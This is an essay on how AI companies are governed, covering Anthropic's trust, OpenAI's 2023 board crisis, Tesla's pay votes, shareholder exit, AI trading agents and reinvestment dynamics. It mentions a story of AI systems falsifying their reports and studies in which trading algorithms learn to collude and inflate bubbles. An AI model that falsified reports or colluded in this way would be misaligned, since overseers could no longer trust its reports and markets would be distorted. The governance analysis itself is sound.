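| SpaceX, which absorbed the AI company xAI in 2026 | Elon Musk, who had about 79% of the votes before that merger | Too few votes to outvote him |

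Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who by design have no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). When the company went public, the trust had only four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

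The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so four of the seven are enough. Four founders and the four trustees can therefore choose the entire board between them. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among the ordinary Class A shares, which would give public shareholders much more influence. Otherwise, Anthropic warned investors, Class A shareholders generally can't affect the result of any vote "regardless of how they vote", though they can sell their shares.

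Owning a large stake doesn't guarantee a vote. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the flotation and Google owned 13.4%, but neither could vote on general matters. If they sold their shares to an unconnected buyer, those shares would usually gain a vote, but that would only divide the remaining 49.9% of the votes among more people.

The trust also loses its board majority if one of its four seats is vacant. One of its directors resigned in May 2026. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found the seat still vacant in October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. For at least four months, the trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to, though it could have restored it by filling the seat. Holders of preferred stock, mostly outside investors, then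 controlled one of the three shareholder seats. After the flotation, the founders' votes decide all three.

### Who can overrule the guardians

People have argued about the trust's real power since Anthropic announced it in 2023. An early post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that the company had not published the details. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School thought the stockholders' power over the trust was its best feature. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said that trustees who knew a large majority of investors could dismiss them would push the company in their preferred direction but back off before doing serious damage.

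The public offering seems to have changed who holds this power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which let them vote on a few protected matters but give them no claim on profits.

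Those shares could be a useful check while Anthropic has thousands of employees, because the founders have to persuade people who know the company well. The check would weaken as AI took over the work. If the staff fell to 50 and only current employees could vote the shares, management would have chosen all 50 voters. To preserve the check, a company could let former employees keep their votes.

Choosing directors gives the trust only indirect control over what an AI system does. The trust has no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law professor in Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Directors could impose such a requirement or dismiss executives who ignored their wishes. But unless they impose the requirement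 in advance, they may hear about a release only after it has happened.

OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director. An agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025 also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, an internal group assesses the risks, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether the safeguards are good enough, so the committee has to intervene to stop a release he has approved.

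Fried doubts that it would. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and he says Altman selected them. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals but worries that people who serve on both boards will find the profits hard to ignore. Two directors are partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who wrote the story about AI systems that falsify their reports, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

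### Four days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody could outvote the directors, because a non-profit controlled the company and the company's investors had no right to elect the board. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

The staff had forced the directors to reverse the decision. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many acted out of loyalty to Altman, but the crisis also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. If the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with valuable software but almost nobody to improve it.

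Investors had no votes to use either, but Microsoft could offer the employees jobs and the computing power to continue their work, and its offer made their threat to resign believable. The board had complete formal authority over the company but could not stop employees from leaving.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety than many accounts suggest. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, led to Altman's dismissal. Fried argues that the directors still got the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman got his job back and several prominent safety researchers later left.

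If AI systems did 95% of OpenAI's work, a walkout by every employee would remove about a twentieth of its labour. The board could then dismiss a chief executive without much fear of the staff, which would strengthen its formal power, provided the AI systems obeyed it. If they obeyed the chief executive instead, he would be harder to remove than Altman was, since he wouldn't have to persuade 770 people to support him. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has this kind of power because its members command the AI directly and don't need the staff's support.

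Leverage like Microsoft's would probably survive automation, because a company that needs few people would still need an enormous amount of computing power. Zinner reports that Anthropic has committed to pay roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Several suppliers also own non-voting shares in Anthropic, and their contracts govern when it can draw financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. In a crisis, though, a supplier with no votes could have more influence than a pension fund with many.

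### Tesla's shareholders vote for their chief executive

Each Tesla share carries one vote, so Elon Musk has had to win votes from other shareholders. In 2018 shareholders approved a pay package for him that came to be worth about $56 billion. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued. A Delaware judge cancelled the package in January 2024, finding that Musk, with only about 22% of the stock, had effectively controlled the negotiations and that the board had not told shareholders enough about its ties to him.

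Tesla asked its shareholders to approve the same package again that June, and about 72% of the votes cast by people other than Musk and his brother were in favour. The judge decided that the second vote did not make the package valid. In December 2025, after the lawsuit had held up the pay for almost two years, the Delaware Supreme Court restored the package, ruling that cancelling all of it had been the wrong remedy.

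In January 2024 Musk wrote that he would be uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. In November 2025 shareholders approved a new pay package that could give him another 12% or so of the company if Tesla met a series of targets, including a market value of $8.5 trillion. More than 75% of the votes, including Musk's own, were in favour, although ISS and Glass Lewis had advised against the package.

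It would be wrong to describe these shareholders as powerless. They could have refused, and many may have thought the package was a good deal. But they were choosing under a threat. Suppose they believe Tesla is worth $1 trillion with Musk and $800 billion without him. Then any package that costs them less than $200 billion leaves them better off than losing him. The most a chief executive can demand is

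value of the company with him − value without him

An AI chief executive could shrink this difference. If shareholders could hire a system that ran Tesla as well as Musk does, they would lose little if he left and would have no reason to pay him to stay. They would be worse off if the best system belonged to him. Musk also controls SpaceX and its AI division, so he could threaten to withhold the software as well as his own work. A board could protect itself by making sure it can switch to another developer's system.

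Tesla's shareholders also made future lawsuits harder when they agreed in June 2024 to move the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas. A 2025 Texas law lets companies set a minimum stake of up to 3% of the stock for shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf, and Tesla's board chose 3%. At a market value of $1 trillion, that is $30 billion of shares. Small shareholders could try to combine their holdings, but someone in Tornetta's position could no longer bring such a case alone.

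### Whether outside shareholders do worse

Investors often buy shares with weak voting rights and still make money. The finance professor Jay Ritter found that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Lichtenberg reports from Ritter's data going back to 1980 that technology companies with dual-class shares outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after going public, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

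These figures don't show that extra votes cause good returns. Investors will accept poor terms from a founder whose company they badly want to own, so the most promising companies can most easily float with dual-class shares. Three years is also a short time, and the advantage may not last. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that dual-class companies tend to start with higher valuations than similar companies and lose the advantage as they age. This may be because a founder's judgement is most valuable early on, while the problems of being unable to remove her build up later.

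Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), compared companies by the gap between controlling insiders' votes and their claim on profits. Where the gap was wider, chief executives received more pay, acquisitions more often lost money for shareholders, and outside investors put a lower value on each dollar of cash the company held. Jensen and Meckling's argument about perquisites would predict this, and other shareholders also cannot dismiss a founder who holds most of the votes.

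If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges to give away wealth, the gap between their voting power and their financial stake will be unusually wide. But the pledges are some evidence that they care about more than getting richer. No earlier study covers many companies like theirs.

### Why a company might want protection from its shareholders

People with a small financial stake also lose less money when the company acts cautiously. Suppose delaying a new AI model would cost the company $10 billion and spare the public $50 billion of harm for which nobody could sue. Ordinary shareholders would together lose the $10 billion, and those who consider only their returns from this company would vote against the delay. A founder with 2% would lose $200 million, and a trustee with no shares would lose nothing. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* similarly argues that having no financial interest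 helps the trustees balance the public's interests against stockholders'. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may also weigh the two.

Some shareholders would favour the delay without any such arrangement. An investor in an index fund owns small parts of the hospitals, banks and ferry companies that a dangerous model might damage. If she bears the same fraction of the $50 billion as of the $10 billion, she wants the delay too. Taking the vote away from shareholders like her excludes people who would support caution as well as people who might oppose it.

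Fried and Reiter use the history of Ben & Jerry's to argue that protecting directors from investors can also fail badly. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli partner's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their Unilever investments. Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in six months, though other things may have contributed. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes, and it later separated from its whole ice cream business.

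Unilever bypassed its guardians by signing a contract they couldn't undo. The managers of an AI company could do something similar by licensing a model before the safety committee had examined it. Requiring advance notice would help prevent this. The charter Anthropic had before going public required the company to notify the trust before certain transfers of sufficiently capable models, which gave the trust's directors a chance to object.

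Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had ever given such guardians power over investors, and two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, had already faced a crisis. Three cases are too few to show that the idea can't work. But if nobody can remove the guardians, a great deal depends on who they are. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and noted that the founders had helped select the first ones. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to overseeing a company, but not to overseeing AI safety.

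Founders may not feel free to slow down even if nobody can outvote them. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed to get AI systems to improve their successors. In his reading, the company would pace its development of more powerful models only as part of an industry-wide effort.

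## Whether selling shares still disciplines companies

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder can still sell their shares, which requires neither a majority nor access to the company's logs. But the buyer pays the seller, so the sale doesn't change the company's own funds. Selling therefore disciplines a company only if it lowers the share price and someone with power over the company cares about the drop.

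### What a lower price costs a company

Suppose an AI-run company has 900 million shares and wants to raise $10 billion for new factories. At $100 a share, it has to issue 100 million new shares, and its existing owners keep 90% of the company. If heavy selling has pushed the price down to $80, it has to issue 125 million, and they keep 87.8%, so they give up more of the future profits. A company that pays for the factories out of its profits doesn't have to issue shares, so its owners avoid this loss. If it is also buying back shares, a low price helps the owners who stay, because the same money buys more shares.

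A lower price also hurts human executives who own stock. One with a million shares loses $20 million when the price falls from $100 to $80, whereas an AI chief executive has no personal wealth at stake. The board could instead instruct the AI to raise the share price over the long run, and the AI might pursue that goal more steadily than a person pursues a bonus. But the price would then matter to the AI only because of that instruction, which the board could remove.

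A low share price can also attract a takeover bid, but the bid will fail if the founders hold most of the votes and refuse to sell. When founders control an AI-run company, selling its shares may put pressure on it only by raising the cost of new money.

### Every seller needs a buyer

When an owner sells shares in a company, somebody else then owns them, so the owners as a whole can't leave by selling. Selling instead lowers the price until enough people are willing to hold the shares.

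How far a share price falls when owners sell depends on why they are selling. Suppose investors expect a share to be worth $110 in a year and want a 10% return, so they pay $100. Some owners then sell because they dislike how the company's AI treats its customers. The remaining investors have to hold more of the company than they would like, so they want a 12% return, and the price drops to about $98. If bad news had instead convinced everybody that the share would be worth only $88 in a year, the price would have dropped to $80. Selling therefore punishes a company much less for conduct that only some owners dislike than for losing money.

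The sellers' votes go to the buyers, who probably care less about the customers. The company therefore pays slightly more for capital and its shareholders become less critical, much as Hirschman warned.

Human shareholders could all sell their shares only if the buyers weren't human. The company could buy back its own shares, or other AI-run firms could buy them, as in the earlier example of two firms that bought each other. The sellers would then have cash but would no longer own the economy.

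### How much of the decision is already automated

A saver wants to retire at 65 and does not want to own companies whose AI can ignore the board. Her fund manager decides that the ferry company fails this test and that the fund should sell its 10,000 shares. A program splits the order into a hundred small trades to avoid depressing the price too much. The saver has set the goal, the manager has chosen which shares to sell, and the program has carried out the sale.

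Computers have carried out trades for years. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, cited a 2017 estimate that algorithm-based hedge funds did about 27% of all share trading. Algorithms were involved in more trading than that, because the estimate leaves out other investors who use programs only to place their orders. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the current wave as different because it automates the decisions themselves.

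Many savers already hold funds that pick shares by a simple rule. According to the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026), index funds held 53.7% of the money in long-term US funds and 63.8% of the money in funds that invest mainly in US shares. If the ferry company runs its AI badly, an index fund can't sell the company's shares in response. The saver can leave the fund, but so little of her money is in the ferry company that its share price would barely move. However, the institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* reports that index funds focused on US shares owned only 19% of the US stock market at the end of 2025, so the owners of most shares remain free to sell them.

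Funds in which AI chooses the shares are still rare. ThinkAdvisor (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that large firms use AI for research and many other tasks but generally keep a person involved when trading real money. Even at Bracket22, a hedge fund with four AI agents and one human, the founder, Brian Kelly, makes the final decisions, and he trades only his own money. He says the agents and their computing cost $30,000–40,000 a year, compared with about $5 million for his previous fund, but he has not disclosed his returns (Wallstreetcn, *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*). Small investors have been less cautious, and some Americans now let AI agents manage their portfolios, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026).

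### Can AI investors tell good companies from bad?

Selling shares disciplines badly run companies only if some investors can recognise those companies. The most careful recent test is *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), in which six small and mid-size language models traded 56 large US stocks through the crash of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising one of 2026. The models decided what to buy and sell every five trading days. They received each headline only after its publication, and in some runs Wang hid the companies' names so that the models couldn't rely on what they remembered.

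None of the 91 runs showed statistically significant skill. In the median run, 78% of the return came from holding shares at all and from favouring broad types, such as fast-growing companies. Wang also compared each decision with picking a random stock from the same industry on the same day. The average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, and luck alone would put it at the 50th. The models favoured stocks with good news, but the two that Wang tested without headlines earned just as much.

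AI models have mostly done badly in contests with real or simulated money too. In the Alpha Arena series, eight leading models each traded US technology stocks in four two-week contests, starting each contest with $10,000. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. These contests were too short to prove much. In Wang's test, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

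Some results look much better. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) reports a test on Chinese shares in which one model gained 85.3% and another lost 24.2%, while the market index gained 36.9%. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose simulated account rose 34.5% in under six months, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. However, that account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language models' advice, and it had a larger fall than the fund during the period.

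Human professionals rarely beat the market either. Only one in four actively managed funds survived the past decade and outperformed comparable index funds, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026). The public record may understate what AI can do, since Wang did not test the strongest models and anyone whose AI beats the market has good reason to keep it secret. But savers who handed their money to agents like Wang's would put little more pressure on bad companies than if they bought an index fund.

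The agents were much better at following orders. Wang told one of them to keep 30% of its money in cash when markets looked uncertain, and its holdings of shares fell by 30.3 percentage points on average, with a drop in all six comparisons. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied two trading platforms that let users set their agents' risk level on a five-point slider and give written instructions. On one platform the slider settings overrode conflicting written instructions, but on the other, written instructions often led agents to trade more frequently than the user's setting allowed. An owner who wants her agent never to hold shares in a certain kind of company would therefore do better to have the software block the purchase than to rely on a written instruction.

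Barton and colleagues also found that what agents saw on screen affected what they bought. One platform listed the three tokens that had risen most. Agents bought the third-place token 1.75 times as often as would be expected from the fourth-place token, which was not listed. Whoever designs such a list for millions of savers' agents could direct a lot of money without changing anyone's instructions.

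### When many agents sell at once

AI investors that run on the same model may make the same mistakes. On the first platform that Barton and colleagues studied, 3,454 active accounts traded speculative crypto tokens with their users' money, all through the same model. On one day, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. The platform also recorded 3,878 occasions when at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. If most savers' agents ran on one model and it misread the ferry company's financial statements, the agents could sell the shares just as suddenly.

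Different models can trade very differently. In one Alpha Arena contest, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. A simultaneous sell-off would be less likely in a market with many models, but savers might still choose the one or two with the best recent results.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 showed how automated trading can move prices for reasons unrelated to how companies are run. Critch and Russell recount that trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off US shares within minutes, and that people later reversed the damage. US exchanges then began to pause trading in individual shares after sudden price moves, and later added price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price. Regulators also ordered the exchanges and brokers to build a common record of orders.

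Those changes make a sudden collapse less likely, but they don't help a company learn why its shares have fallen. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that order records show what an AI agent bought or sold but not why. The agent's own explanation may be wrong, and none of the studies reviewed in the paper recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. The guidance on model risk that US bank regulators issued in April 2026 doesn't cover AI agents. A ferry company whose shares fell by a fifth because AI agents sold them might not know whether to fix its engines, restore human oversight or wait for the price to recover.

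### Algorithms that learn to trade gently

Informed investors normally push a share's price towards its true value by competing to profit from what they know. In the 2025 version of their study, Dou and colleagues tested whether trading algorithms would also compete. They simulated a market in which two algorithms knew what an asset was worth and chose how much to trade. Other traders bought and sold at random, and a market maker set the price. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

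Each algorithm kept a score for every possible trade in every situation. After a trade, it updated the score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

Here α, the weight on the latest result, was 0.01, and ρ, the weight on the future, was 0.95. The algorithms usually made the trade with the highest score but sometimes tried a random one, which they did less often as they learned. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions and ended a session only after the strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds.

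They measured the results on this scale:

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

If competing traders would earn $6 million, a cartel would earn $10 million and the algorithms earn $9 million, the score is 0.75. The average score was between 0 and 1 whether random trading was light or heavy, so in both cases the algorithms earned more on average than competing traders would.

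When there was little random trading, each algorithm could infer from the price whether the other had traded aggressively. Both learned to trade gently, and a large price move led both to trade aggressively for a while, which worked as a punishment. When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms became too cautious by accident. Suppose an algorithm scores an aggressive trade at 100 and a gentle one at 99.5. One unlucky result of zero lowers the aggressive trade's score to 99, so the algorithm switches to the gentle trade and may never learn that the result was bad luck. A lucky result of 200 raises the score to 101, but the algorithm then repeats the trade and soon finds out its real value. Over time, the algorithms therefore give up aggressive trades and don't return to them.

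Either way, prices reflected less of what the algorithms knew. Suppose the ferry company's AI is skipping engine inspections, and informed traders realise that the company's $100 shares are worth only $80. Competition among these traders might push the price down to $82, but if they all sell less aggressively, it might fall only to $90, and the company would escape much of the penalty.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion", asking how there could be a secret agreement without an agreement. The complaint is fair, and Dou and colleagues themselves note that competition law mostly looks for communication or shared intent. But prices are less informative whatever the behaviour is called. A better reason for doubt is that the algorithms needed at least 20 million rounds to settle down, in a market whose rules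 never changed. Firms can train algorithms in simulations before using them, but real markets have more competitors, and adding competitors reduced the effect.

Algorithms that can plan ahead may cause a different problem. Goldstein (2026) told a European Central Bank forum about a later study in which such algorithms learned to buy together, inflate a bubble and then sell together. Using models from different developers may not prevent this, since *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing language models did not reliably stop them from colluding on product prices.

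### Sharper exit or a penalty for human oversight

AI managers could give ordinary savers a power to sell that few have now. Instead of buying an index fund, a saver could have an AI manager hold hundreds of shares directly and leave out any company that lets one executive rewrite its AI's instructions. The manager could check every company's disclosures each day, and evidence that agents follow simple rules suggests it could do this fairly reliably. If many managers published the same rule in advance, companies would know what to change to win investors back, which would give sellers a little of the influence that voters have.

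Most savers may just ask their AI managers for the highest return. Only about 2% of eligible Vanguard investors have chosen a voting policy, and few might write rules for selling shares. Managers told to seek the highest return would move money out of any company that human oversight made less profitable.

Even a small difference in growth can have a large effect on the share price. If a company's dividend grows at a steady rate forever, then

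share price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose two companies will each pay $5 a share next year and investors require a 12% return. One keeps people involved in major decisions and grows by 8% a year. The other leaves everything to AI and grows by 9%. The last column adds a 1% chance each year, starting after the first dividend, that the faster company makes a mistake that ruins its shareholders.

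| | Keeps human oversight | Drops it | Drops it and risks ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth while it survives | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Share price | $125 | $167 | $122 |
| New shares needed to raise $10 billion | 80 million | 60 million | 82 million |

Without the risk of ruin, the careful company is worth a quarter less per share and needs a third more new shares to raise the same money. Its board would be under pressure to drop the oversight, even if no shareholder wanted that. The formula overstates the gap because growth rates don't stay the same forever, but the careful company would still be worth less.

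If the faster company risks ruin, selling shares favours the careful one instead. That depends on investors knowing about the risk, which is difficult if they can't understand how the AI makes decisions. It also depends on shareholders bearing the loss. If a mistake would mainly hurt the public, the faster company could stay more valuable. However, an AI managing a saver's whole portfolio might count the damage to the other companies she owns shares in.

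Investors therefore seem more likely to penalise companies for slow oversight by default, unless funds build some concern for oversight into their standard products. Savers who care about oversight could also refuse to buy new shares, which denies a company money directly, whereas selling existing shares does so only by lowering the share price. These savers would have the most influence while AI-run companies still need outside money for factories and data centres, and much less once profits can pay for them.

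## Whether competition forces owners to reinvest everything

A company that can build factories from its own profits no longer needs investors' money, and competition gives it a reason to stop paying dividends. Money paid out as dividends can't be spent on machines, so rivals that pay out nothing will grow faster. Over a long enough time, nearly all wealth might then belong to companies and owners that reinvest everything they earn, rather than to people who spend part of their income.

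In his dispute with Christiano over the Production Web, Critch expected entities whose only plan is to acquire more resources to outcompete those that also want other things, such as good relationships with their children. Christiano asked whether he meant that investment must rise to 100% because anyone who invests less gets outcompeted, and Critch said yes. Christiano agreed that people who save more would gain a larger share of wealth, but thought this would happen "very, very slowly". He estimated that if an owner saved 95% when the average was 99%, her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

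### How quickly a lighter saver falls behind

An owner's reinvestment rate is the share of her returns that she puts back into productive capital instead of consuming. If everyone earns the same return, wealth grows in proportion to this rate. Suppose she reinvests a fraction s of her returns and the average owner reinvests m. While the economy grows G-fold, her wealth grows G^(s/m)-fold, so

fraction of her starting share that she keeps = G^((s − m)/m)

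In Christiano's example the exponent is −4/99, so the owner keeps about 69% of her starting share after the economy has grown 10,000-fold (G = 10,000). This is a smaller loss than he estimated. Her share halves only after the economy has grown about 28-million-fold. The table shows the results for other owners when the average reinvestment rate is 99%.

| Her reinvestment rate | Starting share kept after 100-fold growth | Starting share kept after 10,000-fold growth | Growth of her own wealth over the same 10,000-fold growth |
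|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95% | 91% | 9,100-fold |
| 95% | 83% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 1,700-fold |
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 100-fold |

These figures assume equal returns, no taxes and that nobody adds to their capital from wages. They also measure time by how much the economy grows instead of in years. An economy growing by 3% a year takes 312 years to grow 10,000-fold, but one growing by 30% a year takes only 35. In the faster economy, Christiano's owner would lose almost a third of her share within her lifetime.

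The percentages are shares of the owner's returns, not of her wealth. An owner who earns 10% on her wealth each year and spends 5% of it is spending half of her returns, which puts her in the bottom row.

She doesn't have to spend more as she gets richer, though. If she has $10 million, earns 10% and spends $200,000 a year, she can set aside $2 million to cover her spending forever and reinvest everything the other $8 million earns. She will always have at least 80% of what she would have had by spending nothing. Christiano similarly thought that keeping people safe and as comfortable as they are now would take very little consumption. But keeping spending fixed works much better for the rich. Someone with $600,000 who needs $60,000 a year has nothing left to reinvest, so their share shrinks towards zero.

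### Spending later instead of spending less

Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to a race to settle the universe between a civilisation that wants to fill it with people leading happy lives and one that wants only to expand. He argued that the first could expand almost exactly as fast as the second by sending out self-copying probes that put off creating happy lives until they reached the most distant galaxies. The extra instructions might take up a billionth of a probe's data storage and slow the probe by a trillionth. At that rate, the first civilisation's probes would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after the rival's had travelled 10 billion light years. Error-correcting codes would keep the instructions intact from copy to copy.

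Shulman's argument depends on the race ending. The universe's expansion puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach, so a tiny handicap doesn't have forever to add up. With unlimited room, even a handicap of one part in a trillion would eventually matter. One reader replied that the plan would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another worried that settlers would have to use everything they had for defence. Shulman thought the huge distances between stars would help protect the settlers, and that they could use their resources quickly instead of guarding them for trillions of years.

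A shareholder could follow the same plan by telling her AI manager to reinvest nearly everything while returns are high and pay her once growth slows. She would give up very little of her share, but she would depend on the manager still obeying her then and on courts still recognising her claim. If she took dividends every year instead, she would find out much sooner if either had failed.

### What economists know about who survives

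Economists have studied a similar question for decades, usually to find out whether markets drive out foolish investors. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, reviewed this work. In the simplest markets they describe, investors can bet on every possible event and the economy doesn't grow. Each investor then has a survival index:

survival index = log(patience) − error in beliefs

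Patience is the weight an investor gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. In the main example, it is also the fraction of her wealth that she keeps invested each year. The error measures how far her probabilities are from the true ones. An investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

Suppose the sea is calm in 60% of years, and two investors bet on the weather. One knows the true odds and keeps 95% of her wealth invested. The other thinks the sea is calm in 70% of years but keeps 98% invested. Their indices are about −0.051 and −0.043, so the more patient investor eventually takes over the market even though he is wrong about the weather. This supports Critch's view of which investors win, but also Christiano's view of how fast they win, because the patient investor's wealth relative to his rival's doubles only about every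 81 years.

Growth can favour investors for whom extra consumption loses its appeal slowly. Blume and Easley's version of the index for a growing economy also accounts for this. Suppose a person's satisfaction from consuming an amount c is −1/c, which rises towards a ceiling, while an AI system investing for itself has satisfaction 2√c, which has no ceiling. Both are equally patient and know the true odds. If the economy grows by 5% a year and the AI system already owns nearly everything, the person's consumption grows by only 1.25% a year, and her share of total consumption halves about every 18 years. Her share falls by her own choice, because she expects to be richer later and so prefers to spend more now. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) similarly found that only one investor survives in the long run, and that in a growing economy it is the one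 who is effectively less averse to risk.

These results are less reliable in markets where investors can't insure against everything. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich* (2006) showed that accurate investors may not win there. For example, optimists may bid up share prices until accurate investors decide that saving isn't worthwhile, spend more and lose their place in the market. In a more recent model, *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), the survival of less rational traders depends on how the different types of trader affect each other and on differences in the frictions they face, such as trading costs. The model uses equations from evolutionary biology. Blume and Easley had criticised other economists for adopting such equations without showing that they describe markets.

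Another group of researchers, including Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, assumed that everybody saves at the same rate and asked which investment rule wins. Their answer was to divide money among assets in proportion to their expected payouts. If the ferry company is expected to account for 2% of all payouts, the investor puts 2% of her money into it. Under certain conditions, she drives out investors who use other simple rules. Following this rule takes a good forecast but no special talent for trading, so ordinary owners who save enough may be able to keep up.

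### A company that hoards and an owner who reinvests

Competition can favour companies that never pay dividends without favouring owners who never receive them. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which companies that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost certainly fail eventually. If the ferry company keeps $50 million in reserve and pays out everything above that, a run of bad years will eventually use up the reserve. A company that hoards cash has a chance of lasting forever, so after a long time almost all surviving companies will be ones that didn't maximise the expected value of their dividends.

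But the ferry company's owners received its dividends before it failed. If they invested the money in other companies, they may be richer than the surviving company's owners. Someone who looked only at the surviving companies would wrongly conclude that competition had punished the owners for taking dividends.

When the ferry company pays a $10,000 dividend to a shareholder who owns 1% of it, she can spend the money or buy shares with it. If she buys shares, she reinvests her whole dividend even if the company reinvests none of its profit. The company can pay for its ships by selling new shares, perhaps to the same people who received the dividends. It then has as many ships as if it had kept the money, although her stake may be slightly larger or smaller.

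Taxes make this route more expensive. If the government takes $2,000 of her $10,000, she can reinvest only 80% of the payout. If the average owner avoids the tax by holding companies that pay no dividends, she is in the 80% row of the table and loses about five-sixths of her share over 10,000-fold growth. Governments could remove this disadvantage by taxing profits equally whether or not companies pay them out.

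A company that keeps all its profits can still make its owners rich if they can eventually get the money out. They can sell their shares to someone who expects a payout later, or elect directors who will order one. If no shareholder will ever be able to get a payout, a buyer has no reason to pay for the shares except the hope of reselling them. Owners therefore need the power to demand a dividend, even if they don't need one every year.

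### What the largest technology companies pay out

The biggest spenders on AI have recently moved a long way towards reinvesting everything. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, mostly AI data centres, while their operations brought in $542.9 billion in cash (Ehsan, 2026, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*). Their capital spending had never before exceeded their operating cash flow in records going back to 2011.

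| First nine months | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share buybacks | $81.8 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Dividends | $33.9 billion | $37.0 billion |
| Total payouts as a share of operating cash flow | 27.4% | 9.3% |
| Cash left after capital spending | $143.5 billion | −$14 billion |

Spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft is still rising. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that the four companies spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier and plan to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026.

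These companies cut buybacks but raised dividends, which investors tend to treat as a long-term commitment. In effect, they paid for both out of reserves, borrowing and share sales. Alphabet, which has bought back no shares in 2026, raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares and $29 billion by borrowing. The companies therefore still depend on outside investors. Cancelling every payout and spending the money on data centres would have raised their capital spending by only about 9%, so payouts are not the main limit on their growth.

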